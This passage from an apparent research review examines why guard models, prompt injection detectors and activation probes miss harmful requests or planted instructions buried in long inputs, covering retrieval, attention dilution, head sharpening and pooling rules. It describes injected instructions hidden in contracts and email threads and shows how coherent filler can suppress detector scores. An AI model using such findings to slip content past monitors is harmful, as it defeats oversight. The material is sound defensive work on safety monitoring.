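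Position also made little difference to gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard, two of the models that lost the least overall. Three others had gaps of 38 to 44 points between positions at 8,192 and 16,384 words. An average over five positions, three of them in the middle, is therefore a poor measure of how such a model handles a request at the end of a long prompt.

Chen and colleagues placed 800 passages in three other kinds of filler and tested six of the models to check whether the decline was specific to Wikipedia text.

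| Filler | Recall at 256 words | At 2,048 words | At 8,192 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 69% | 44% | 30% | 27% |
| Computer code | 84% | 66% | 57% | 49% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 51% | 44% | 39% |

Recall fell in all three, but the models consistently found harmful passages more easily in code than in conversation. Each percentage appears to rest on only about 50 harmful texts, judged by six models, so small differences between percentages mean little. The gap between code and conversation at 256 words is larger, at 15 points, and the share of harmful text can't explain it because the passages and lengths were the same. A request written in ordinary language may stand out more from code than from other requests.

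### The effect of retrieved documents

Wikipedia text also gets into prompts through ordinary use. Many chatbots search a document collection and add the results to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects guard models. The researchers took 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and used a keyword search to retrieve five Wikipedia passages for each. Three versions of Llama Guard and two OpenAI models prompted to act as guards judged every question with and without the passages. The guards also judged the same 54,179 chatbot answers twice, once with the plain question and once with the question and passages.

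On average, the passages reversed 10.9% of judgements on questions and 8.4% of those on answers. The rates for individual models ranged from 3% to 24% on questions and from 5% to 15% on answers. All of the questions were harmful, and 72% of the reversals on them were new misses, in which the judgement changed from "unsafe" to "safe". The rest were corrections from "safe" to "unsafe".

The first added passage caused most of the reversals. When gpt-oss-20b judged answers, it reversed 12.4% of its verdicts with one added passage and 15.5% with eight. For the other models, adding more passages after the first raised the rate by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that neither text length nor the number of documents is likely to be the main cause.

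This is a reasonable argument against length but a weak one against dilution. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 160 words. For a 15-word question, the first such passage cuts the harmful share from 100% to about 9%, and the next four cut it to about 2%, so most of the fall in share also comes with the first passage. That passage also introduces a new prompt layout, with an instruction to answer using the documents, and the experiment did not test this layout without documents.

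Adding passages also changed the direction of the reversals, which the total count doesn't show. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's reversals on harmful questions were new misses, so corrections offset most of them. With ten passages, 95% were new misses. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%. Additional passages therefore made these two models miss more harmful questions, as dilution would predict.

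On 1,569 safe questions that resemble harmful ones, adding five passages of harmless encyclopedia text reversed about 14% of verdicts. Two thirds of these reversals corrected "unsafe" to "safe". The added text thus moved verdicts on questions towards "safe" whether or not the question was harmful, much as false alarms fell in most rows of the LongGuard table. Verdicts on answers were less predictable. The researchers checked 200 reversals by hand and found that 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", which dilution by harmless text can't explain.

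She and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Setting gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer reduced reversals by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling models to ignore retrieved documents reduced reversals in eight of ten comparisons, but for four of the five models judging questions, it raised the proportion of reversals that were new misses.

### Is related or random filler worse?

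Chen and colleagues found that recall was about 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the harmful passage than when it was random. The only exception was gpt-oss-safeguard, which had higher recall with random filler. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the risky subject active in the model's internal processing.

She and her colleagues mostly found the opposite. When models judged answers, replacing relevant passages with random ones reduced reversals by 1.4 to 2.6 points in four of the five models. When they judged questions, random passages caused fewer reversals in three models and more in two. The researchers think relevant documents are more likely than random ones to distract a model from the question or answer it has to judge.

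The two studies may not be measuring the same thing. Reversals include corrections, so a related passage that helped a model recognise a harmful question would count against the model in one study and in its favour in the other. The studies also searched for related text differently. Chen and colleagues searched by similarity of meaning, after removing anything a guard model had flagged, while She and colleagues matched keywords and describe no such filter. When She and colleagues switched to a search based on meaning, reversals on questions fell for every model, which fits the idea that the kind of search matters. In both studies, relevance had a small effect compared with adding filler at all.

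### Hidden instructions in long documents

Prompt injection detectors have to find a planted instruction in a document that may otherwise be harmless. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven detectors on legal contracts. They inserted instructions meant to influence an AI system reviewing the contract, then compared each detector's score for the instruction alone with its verdict on the contract containing it. Most detectors scored contracts in windows of 512 tokens, so at most a page or so of surrounding text could dilute the instruction.

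This comparison separates instructions that a detector missed only when filler surrounded them from those it missed even alone. The detector ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four instructions in typical chatbot language when they stood alone, but only 2% of the contracts containing those three. PIGuard flagged all four alone and 54% of the contracts containing them. Dilution rarely explained the misses when the instructions used legal language. Among detectors that left most unaltered contracts unflagged, none flagged more than two of the five legal instructions even alone. A benchmark that reports only recall on long documents would count both kinds of failure together, although better pooling could fix only those caused by dilution.

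In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in research papers, résumés, code changes and email threads that ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Most of the nine detectors they tested were close to useless, either because they flagged clean documents or because they missed attacks. A detector based on DistilBERT, a small language model, flagged every clean document in the synthetic test set, while one from ProtectAI missed every attack. PIShield raised no false alarms there, but missed between 13% of attacks (in code changes) and 85% (in email threads).

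Results for one kind of document may not hold for another. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% to 95% of the clean documents in LongPIBench, depending on the type, whereas its larger version flagged about 1% of the clean contracts in one of Heimann and colleagues' two collections and 0.2% in the other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate the effects of dilution from those of position.

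### Share, length or changed context

It is still unclear whether these losses come from the falling share of harmful text, the length of the input itself, or the effect of the surrounding text on how the model interprets the harmful passage. For instance, the surrounding text might make a request look like part of an encyclopedia article.

The main evidence that recall depends on the share of the input that is harmful comes from a control in which Chen and colleagues repeated the harmful passage instead of adding filler. Recall fell by 18 points with copies and 51 with filler. They also found that the models' attention to the harmful passage shrank as they added filler, but not as they added copies.

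The control has a weakness, because repeating a passage adds evidence as well as length. A 100-word passage fits about two and a half times into a 256-word text and about 328 times into a 32,768-word text. The extra copies may therefore hide part of the effect of length on detection, while the unnatural repetition may itself make detection worse. The copies also replace unrelated text, so the gap between the two series could come from the change in context as well as from the harmful text's falling share of the input.

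As a text grows, researchers can keep its harmful share constant by adding different harmful sentences instead of repeating a passage. Recall still fell in the study that did this with general-purpose language models, which supports the idea that length has a separate effect. Ronchetti found that a model's internal activations also changed between short and long inputs. One comparison used only texts in which an answer was checked against a source document and the document supported it. In one language model, the average activations for short texts had a similarity of 0.84 to those for short reference examples of the same kind, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.26 for texts of more than 1,000 tokens but 0.18 for texts of medium length, so the groups must have differed in more than length.

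*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a study of three prompt injection detectors, provides the most direct evidence for changed context. The study used instructions with harmless wording, such as telling a model to answer in emoji or another language. Such an instruction is innocent when a user types it but is an injection when someone hides it in a document. The test surrounded the same instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent harmless document or meaningless padding.

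ProtectAI-v2 assigned the instructions an average attack probability of 0.007 when they were combined with 600 characters of coherent text, and 0.600 when they were combined with the same amount of padding. The instructions had scored 0.52 on their own in a related test, so the coherent text lowered the score and the padding raised it slightly. Length and harmful share don't explain the difference, because both were the same in the two versions. Truncation doesn't either, because texts of this size are well within the detector's 512-token limit.

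Biswas reports this test for two detectors, and only ProtectAI-v2 behaved this way. Prompt Guard 2 gave the instructions a very low score on their own and a near-zero score with either filler. Meaningless padding may also be a poor neutral comparison. If attacks in a detector's training data often contained garbled text, the padding could raise the score. That might explain the slight rise, but not why the coherent document lowered the score almost to zero.

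Several of these explanations could apply to the same model. For each explanation, the table lists the best evidence and a result that the explanation can't account for alone.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Result it cannot explain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller harmful share | Filler reduced recall far more than copies of the passage did (Chen and colleagues) | Two fillers of equal length had opposite effects (Biswas) |
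| Greater length | Recall fell in longer texts with a constant harmful share (*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*) | The first retrieved passage caused most reversals (She and colleagues) |
| Changed context | Coherent text suppressed a score and padding did not (Biswas) | Recall kept falling as more of the same kind of filler was added (Chen and colleagues) |

In very long texts, where recall keeps falling over thousands of words, the best-supported explanation for most of the decline is that harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input. The influence of the surrounding text is a more convincing explanation for the abrupt changes after a single document is added. It is unclear how much length itself matters, because the only estimate for guard models comes from the control with repeated passages.

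### Models that cope better

*AprielGuard* reports a developer's test of its own guard model on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, about half of which contained planted harmful material. The model caught 96% of the harmful texts with a 1% false alarm rate. Its recall was 89% on public benchmarks, which mostly consist of short texts, so there was no sign that longer inputs reduced recall. But when the model explained its reasoning, recall on the long texts dropped to 78%, although false alarms fell to zero. The test's difficulty is hard to judge because the developers built it themselves and report no other guard model's results on it.

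They did compare several models on another of their own tests, a set of simulated records of AI agent activity up to 32,000 tokens long. AprielGuard caught 77% of the harmful records. Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 25%, compared with 94% on the public benchmarks, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 46%, compared with 86%. These drops can't be attributed to dilution alone, because agent records also differ from the benchmarks in format and content. Still, an operator who chose by public benchmark scores would have picked Qwen3Guard, which missed three quarters of the harmful records.

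Larger general-purpose models did much better than specialised detectors on Heimann and colleagues' contracts. Given a prompt describing what to look for, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 almost always scored contracts with injected instructions above their unaltered originals, and it raised no false alarms on 1,193 clean contracts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the contracts nearly as well but flagged about 2% of the clean ones in one collection and 5% in the other. When Opus rechecked only the contracts Haiku flagged, the pair caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of running Opus on every contract.

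## How attention inside a guard model loses the harmful passage

Filler lowers a guard model's recall as if the model averaged scores over the text, though it has no explicit step that does this. The cause appears to be attention, the mechanism by which a language model passes information between tokens. Attention runs in many small units called heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point and outputs the weighted mean of the information it takes from them. The weights always add up to one, so giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for the others.

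The attention budget matters most at the last token of the input, where the model produces its label. There, each head scores every token in the text, giving high scores to tokens that match the pattern it responds to. The head turns these scores into weights with the same softmax formula that some classifiers use for pooling, so every filler token takes some weight away from the harmful passage.

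Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution. Under their bound, a token that scores 3 points higher than each of 10,000 others gets at most 0.2% of the attention weight.

Filler with very low scores does much less damage. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked small language models for a code number stated once in a long text. One model still answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the filler was up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was sentences in the same format as the answer, some of which gave a different code for the same item. A guard model's task is less specific because its input doesn't name the harmful passage it has to find, so ordinary prose may compete with that passage for attention more than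 random numbers competed with the named item in Liu's test.

### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues measured attention in six guard models: Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard and two versions of NemotronGuard. They used the harmful texts from their benchmark, each of which surrounds a harmful passage with Wikipedia filler. For each text, they separately added up the deciding token's attention to the passage, to the filler and to the fixed wording around them, such as the guard's instructions. They then averaged each total over all heads and layers.

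As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model, while attention to the filler rose. Over the same range, a fixed passage's share of the text falls by a factor of 128. The models therefore gave the passage much more attention than if they had weighted every word equally, but too little to keep flagging it.

The second measurement was the logit margin. Before a language model outputs a word, it computes a score, or logit, for every word it could output. The margin is

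margin = logit of "unsafe" − logit of "safe"

and the guard flags the text if the margin is positive. It shrank in all six models, and in several of them the values for harmful texts shifted below zero.

Recall can drop suddenly even if the margin shrinks steadily. If the two labels are the only options, a margin of 3 gives "unsafe" a probability of 95%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of −1 gives 27%. A guard that starts at 3 keeps its verdict after losing two points but reverses it after losing two more. Chen and colleagues found a similar S-shaped relationship between average margin and recall. In one of Liu's models, performance was nearly unaffected until the share of attention on the answer fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply.

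The three measurements also moved together. Across 48 data points, from six models at eight text lengths, the correlation was 0.76 between attention and margin, 0.88 between margin and recall, and 0.73 between attention and recall. But all three fall as texts get longer, so they would be correlated even if they had no influence on each other. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which first subtract the part of each measurement that the logarithm of length predicts. In the same order, these were 0.65, 0.83 and 0.56.

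Partial correlations don't prove that lost attention causes missed passages, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that they do. The calculation controls for length but not for differences between models, so better training could have raised both attention and recall in some of them. The 48 points come from only six models, so they are far from independent. The correlation between margin and recall is also almost guaranteed, because the sign of the margin determines the verdict.

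Liu had far more data, with 126,473 trials on five models. Attention to the answer explained 35% to 58% of the variation in performance, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of length. But among texts without a contradictory answer, where performance barely dropped, attention explained only 2% to 10%. Liu describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

### Hiding the filler and amplifying the passage

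Chen and colleagues then changed the attention directly, using harmful texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words. When they blocked attention to everything except the harmful passage and the fixed wording, average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, recall fell to 24.0%, so shortening the visible text can't explain the gain.

The 24.0% is surprisingly high, since the harmful passage was hidden and the filler had already passed a screening by several guard models. Hiding most of a text may make some models more likely to answer "unsafe", in which case part of the 70.2% isn't real detection either. Hiding the filler also removes its influence on how the model interprets the passage, so this experiment can't distinguish dilution from the effect of changed context.

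Researchers disagree about what this kind of masking measures. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that models solved fewer problems in long inputs even when all the irrelevant tokens were masked. They concluded that length alone hurts performance. If so, lost attention is only part of the explanation.

Liu repeated the procedure and got a similar result on exam questions. But masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered one model's accuracy by 46 points when it searched for a code number, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu points out that masked tokens still occupy positions, which leaves a kind of gap that models never encounter in training. If the masking by Chen and colleagues left such gaps, the guards might recognise more than 70.2% of the passages under normal conditions.

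The second experiment left the filler visible. In a selected 5% of heads, Chen and colleagues multiplied the deciding token's attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights so they again added up to one. Multiplying by 8 would raise a passage's share of a head's attention from 2% to about 14%. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively, while the same change in an equal number of random heads lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

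This is the best evidence that attention plays a causal role, because the text stayed the same. The gain is small compared with the 22 points from hiding the filler, perhaps because the change affected only one token's attention in one of twenty heads.

### Finding the heads that respond to harm

The selected heads resemble the "retrieval heads" already known from general-purpose models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that a small number of heads, about 5% or fewer, are largely responsible for finding a stated fact in a long text. They identified a retrieval head by checking whether it put its largest attention weight on the word in the text that the model was copying as it repeated the fact. Disabling about 5% of all heads, starting with the strongest retrieval heads, pushed every model's score on a fact-finding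 test below 50, whereas disabling random heads lowered scores much less.

A guard model that outputs only a label has nothing to copy. The copying test can also miss heads that respond to meaning instead of exact words, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. Chen and colleagues used a different measure for each head:

selectivity = attention per token of the harmful passage / attention per token of the filler

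A head with a selectivity of 1 treats harmful and harmless tokens alike. Chen and colleagues ranked the heads by selectivity at each of the eight lengths, averaged the ranks and kept the top 5%. Most of these heads were between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. The calculation requires texts with a harmful passage at a known position, but a developer has to do it only once per model. The researchers didn't disable the selected heads, so it is unclear whether the guards depend on them or could use other heads instead.

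Each guard is a general-purpose model that a developer trained to label text. When Chen and colleagues compared each guard with its original model, the heads ranked similarly by attention to the harmful passage, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at 32,768 words. But the top 5% of heads had a share of that attention 8 to 20 percentage points larger in the guard. The researchers conclude that safety training strengthens existing heads and doesn't create new ones. But the two models' sets of heads overlapped by only 9% to 47%, so the training did change which heads responded most strongly.

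### Sharpening attention

Amplification requires knowing where the harmful passage is, which an operator doesn't know. Chen and colleagues therefore developed attention-head sharpening, which lowers the softmax temperature τ in the selected heads. If token i has the score s_i, its weight becomes

a_i = e^(s_i/τ) / (e^(s_1/τ) + e^(s_2/τ) + … + e^(s_n/τ))

A temperature τ of 1 changes nothing, and a value below 1 widens every gap between scores. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score 3 points higher than 9,900 filler tokens. The harmful tokens receive about 17% of the attention weight at τ = 1 and 80% at τ = 0.5. The method needs no labels during use because the selected heads already tend to score harmful tokens above filler, even in long texts. If some filler scores higher than the harmful passage, sharpening gives that filler more weight instead.

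Too much sharpening can do harm. With τ = 0.1 in 10% of the heads, the average F1 score on 256-word texts fell from 82.7 to 79.0. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, calculated for a simplified model that attention scores should be multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that the right factor also depends on how many tokens score close to the highest one. If the factor is too small, the leading tokens get nearly equal weight, and if it is far too large, a single token gets almost all the weight.

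Veličković and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature based on how widely each attention head spread its weight. In a small network trained to find the largest item in a set, this raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 items from 53.8% to only 57.7%.

In the full system, the unmodified guard checks each text first. If it outputs "unsafe", that verdict stands. Otherwise, the guard usually runs again with sharpening, using settings that depend on the text's length and on whether the text is a prompt or a response. Chen and colleagues fitted these settings on part of their own benchmark and kept them fixed for the four other benchmarks. Across all five, the average score of the six guards rose by 12.6 points. The score is recall for the two benchmarks that are collections of attacks and F1 for the other three.

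Sharpening recovered only part of the loss. At 32,768 words, the best single setting raised the average F1 score from 40.2 to 56.2, compared with 82.7 for the unmodified guards at 256 words.

The second run increased the number of tokens processed by 48% for the shortest texts and 76% for the longest. More than half of the benchmark texts were harmful, and many of those needed only one run. In ordinary traffic, nearly every text would need both runs, so the number of tokens processed could nearly double.

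On the LongGuard benchmark, the false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. On two sets of long chatbot responses, it fell from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. The second run can only add flags, so it can't cancel a false alarm. The falls must therefore come from texts for which the unmodified guard gave no usable label, which the paper counts as an error. Some of the 12.6-point gain may also come from supplying these missing labels. The paper doesn't report the gain at the much lower false alarm rates that large chatbots require.

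Sharpening also changes a calculation inside the model, so an operator needs access to the weights. Operators can't add it to a guard available only as an online service.

### Why some guard models resist dilution

The table compares the six guards, ordered by how much attention their top 5% of heads gave the harmful passage at 32,768 words. The recall figures are for the same length, and the last column gives the average gain over the five benchmarks.

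| Guard model | Attention in original model | Attention in guard | Recall | Gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 5.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 1.3 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 3.1% | 13.6% | 32% | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 3.6% | 10.9% | 33% | 1.6 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.8% | 9.4% | 15% | 11.5 points |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 25% | 28.1 points |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 17% | 26.8 points |

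The three guards with the most attention on the harmful passage also had the highest recall, and sharpening helped them least. All three are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, which gave the passage more attention than Meta's Llama models even before safety training. But attention doesn't fully explain recall, since Llama Guard 3 gave the passage more than twice as much attention as NemotronGuard V2 but had lower recall. The base model doesn't fully explain it either, because GuardReasoner is based on Llama and still caught 45% of harmful texts at full length.

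GuardReasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard both reason before giving a verdict, which could help if the reasoning restates the harmful passage close to the verdict. But NVIDIA's NemotronReasoning also reasons, and its recall fell from 77% to 15%. Bansal and colleagues proved that, within one attention layer, a reasoning token can carry no more of the evidence than the weight it gives that evidence. When they tested models on finding a single bug in code or a single error in a transaction log, reasoning improved accuracy on short inputs but barely helped on long ones.

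Two features of gpt-oss-safeguard's design may also protect it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every other attention layer in the underlying model covers only a window of 128 tokens. In those layers, distant filler can't take weight from a harmful passage. Each head can also leave some of its attention weight unassigned, so it doesn't have to spread all of it over irrelevant text. Chen and colleagues analysed only guards whose attention covers the whole text, so they didn't test whether either feature helps.

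Training on long texts may not solve the problem, because *FocuSFT* (2026) argues that dilution affects training as well. If a model gives the relevant passage little weight in a long training example, the resulting update does little to teach it where to focus. To separate these explanations, researchers could train several guards on the same safety data and vary only the original model, the attention design or the length of the training texts.

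## Activation probes and the choice of pooling rule

Researchers can only estimate how a guard model pools evidence inside its attention heads, but an activation probe has an explicit pooling formula, so they can swap one rule for another and compare the results. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared pooling rules in probes that screen prompts for cyber misuse. A probe that averaged its token scores missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the probe they chose missed 3%.

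### How a probe scores tokens, and what it costs

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. In Llama 3.3 70B, the model that McKenzie and colleagues monitored, each list has 8,192 entries. The simplest probe is linear and learns one weight for each entry. Its score for token j is

s_j = w₁x_j1 + w₂x_j2 + … + w_dx_jd

where the x values are the token's activations and d is the length of the list. This resembles a word-weight filter, except that activations reflect the context, so the same word can score differently in different sentences. Many probes first pass the activations through a small neural network.

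A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so filler that follows a harmful passage does not change the passage's token scores. Filler that precedes it may change them before pooling.

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate language model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion per token, a million times as many.

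An attention probe might seem to need more work as a text grows, because its softmax covers every token. Kramár and colleagues show that each head only has to store two numbers, the weighted average so far (A) and the total weight so far (Z). When a new token arrives with weight score a and value v, the head updates the average:

new A = A + β(v − A), where β = e^a / new Z

Z grows with every token, so each new token tends to move the average less. If all weight scores were equal, the millionth token would move the average a millionth of the way toward its own value.

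A probe can slow a system down even though it does little arithmetic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured how much a probe slowed Beam, a large model from the company Reflection AI. The system held back each generated token until its probe score was ready. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by 0.6%.

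### Five pooling rules on million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 prompts, in which all the single-turn attacks were shorter than 10,000 tokens. They also set the thresholds on short prompts. For the long tests, they combined requests with the contents of public code repositories. The benign prompts used ordinary coding questions and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. A 50-token harmful request makes up about 0.006% of a 900,000-token prompt.

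They compared these rules:

- The **mean** averages the scores of a linear probe over all tokens.
- The **exponential moving average** uses a linear probe trained with the mean. At test time it computes e_j = ½s_j + ½e_(j−1) at each token and keeps the highest value.
- **Attention** computes a softmax-weighted mean of learned token values in each of several heads, then adds the heads together.
- **MultiMax** discards the attention weights. It takes the highest token value in each head and adds these maxima together.
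- The **maximum of rolling means** computes an attention-weighted mean within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. McKenzie and colleagues introduced the rolling mean to activation probing, using plain averages.

For each design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and reported the one with the lowest error on the validation data.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long benign prompts | Short attacks missed | False alarms, short benign prompts |
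|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| MultiMax, trained with maxima | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

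Every pooling rule missed between 8% and 15% of short attacks, so a test on short prompts would have revealed little about how the rules differed on long ones.

Two comparisons isolate the effect of the pooling rule well. With linear probes trained in the same way, switching from the mean to the moving average at test time cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. Replacing attention with MultiMax after training cut it from 87.9% to zero. The token scores therefore contained the information needed to detect the attacks, and the original pooling rules had removed it. Comparisons between the linear probes and the others isolate the pooling rule less well, because the others also have a small neural network.

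The attention probe tested by Kramár and colleagues suffered from dilution, as the softmax formula predicts. The paper's percentages correspond to 203 missed attacks out of 231 and no false alarms on 812 benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless write that softmax weighting suffers from "overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms. That term better describes MultiMax after attention training, which flagged 357 of the 812 benign prompts.

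### Where the false alarms come from

An attention probe can learn a high value for a harmless token if it also learns to give that token little weight. Training barely corrects the value, because the token hardly affects the average. MultiMax then discards the weights, so that value can determine the score. Training with maxima pushes down the highest value in each benign example, which probably explains much of the fall in false alarms from 44.0% to 7.8%.

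Another weakness of MultiMax is that each head's maximum can come from a different part of the prompt, so harmless fragments from unrelated files can add up to a high total. This may be why a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long benign prompts, even though it was trained with maxima.

The rolling-mean probe avoided most of these errors, missing 7 of the 231 attacks and flagging 10 of the 812 benign prompts. Its overall error was lower than the original attention probe's in more than 99.6% of statistical resamples. But it was not clearly better than two other designs, one of which used the same trained probe design with MultiMax pooling at test time. That version missed 1.7% of long attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 1.9%.

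The other came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and found the use of maxima on its own. The final probe missed 4.8% of the long attacks, with 1.7% false alarms. This result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts, because the search received feedback on some long inputs.

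All of these false alarm rates are still too high for a probe that blocks users on its own. The selected probe would flag 1.2% of long benign prompts, about twelve times the 0.1% rate at which Anthropic's researchers set their thresholds.

### How error weights change the ranking

Kramár and colleagues also computed an average error for each probe across long and short inputs, using the same error weights as for their thresholds. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions. The published averages don't fit those weights, but they do if missed attacks are weighted 2 instead of 5.

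The difference is large enough to change the ranking. The published error is 6.2% for the mean probe and 8.6% for the moving average. With the stated weight of 5, the error would be about 12.3% for the mean and 8.5% for the moving average. An assessor who saw only the published averages could easily choose the mean probe, even though it missed 229 of 231 long, diluted attacks.

The weights also affect where the threshold is set. In an earlier round of results, missed attacks had a weight of only 1, which favours higher thresholds. In that round, MultiMax after attention training flagged 3.8% of long benign prompts, compared with 44.0% in the later round, and missed only 2.2% of long attacks. This suggests that much of its false alarm problem came from the threshold. But it also missed 24.1% of short attacks, compared with 8.4% in the later round.

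Raising the threshold only for long inputs might avoid that trade-off, since maximum scores tend to rise with length. Attention pooling has the opposite problem. It produces no false alarms on long prompts, which suggests that a lower threshold for them might catch more attacks, though dilution would limit the gain by bringing harmful and benign scores closer together.

### Training on long inputs

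Attention pooling can work on long prompts if the training data includes them, as the last row of the table shows. Missed attacks fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, with 1.2% false alarms. The probe had presumably learned a wider gap between the weights of harmful and ordinary tokens. The gap only had to be wide enough for prompts of about a million tokens, Gemini's limit.

Training cost rose 22-fold because the activations were too large for the processors' memory, and the researchers had to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-mean probe performed about as well when trained only on short prompts.

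Alfano and colleagues trained all their probes on long inputs. Their dataset had 52,387 conversations, mostly sessions in which an AI agent uses tools, with a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000. A language model divided each conversation into distinct requests, actions and explanations, and labelled these chunks as harmful or harmless where it could reach a clear answer. Training used more than a million labelled chunks.

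The company's probe replaces pooling with a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token and uses to compute the token's score. For comparison, the researchers trained one probe that scores each token without such a memory and another that takes an attention-weighted average of everything so far. In every case, a chunk's score was its highest token score, and a single chunk above the threshold flagged the session.

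The first two columns below use a version of AUROC restricted to false alarm rates below 10%, where chance is still 0.5. The last column comes from a separate set of 3,217 benign coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, with thresholds intended to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions.

| Probe | Finding harmful chunks | Finding harmful sessions | Harmless coding sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
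| Memory updated at each token | 0.884 | 0.950 | 0.56% |
| Separate token scores | 0.835 | 0.939 | 0.65% |
| Attention over all text so far | 0.786 | 0.930 | 1.62% |

Attention did worst in all three columns, and by the most in locating harm. A running average has two likely problems here. After a long harmless opening, a new harmful request has to outweigh everything before it. Once the average has risen, it can stay high while the agent refuses or moves on to harmless work.

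The low false alarm rates in the last column show that taking the highest score is workable even for very long sessions. The researchers trained these probes on long sessions and also used long sessions to set the thresholds, unlike in the Gemini experiment. All the probes became less accurate at finding harmful chunks as the amount of preceding text grew. But only 29 test sessions had chunks preceded by 128,000 tokens or more, and their content differed too, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

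Labels for individual chunks mattered more than the choice of pooling rule. In a matched comparison, a probe trained with chunk labels scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, compared with 0.641 for one trained with a single label per session. The probe trained with session labels was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. An operator who only needs to block whole sessions could therefore use the cheaper session labels, but the probe would be much worse at locating the harm.

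AI companies use different pooling rules. Alfano and colleagues list a rolling mean or exponential moving average for Anthropic's probes, windowed attention followed by a maximum for Google's, and attention with a decay for OpenAI's. Cunningham and colleagues found that smoothing the token scores and using a weighted training loss were crucial to the performance of Anthropic's linear probes.

### Different winners on short texts

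The pooling rules that failed on million-token prompts can be the best choice on other tasks. McKenzie and colleagues tested rules for detecting "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in texts of at most 4,000 tokens. Attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, while the maximum and the rolling mean came close on only one set of medical dialogues. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. If so, the multiple instance rule describes the task poorly, and a rule that keeps only the strongest passage discards useful context.

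Even so, their attention probe's score sometimes fell when filler, such as an ordinary request for a holiday itinerary, came before a high-stakes request.

Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets for tasks such as recognising news topics and judging ethical statements, with training and test texts drawn from the same sources. Attention had a median AUROC of 0.975, slightly ahead of 0.969 for MultiMax versions. They conclude that attention may be the best choice when an operator expects no large change between training and use.

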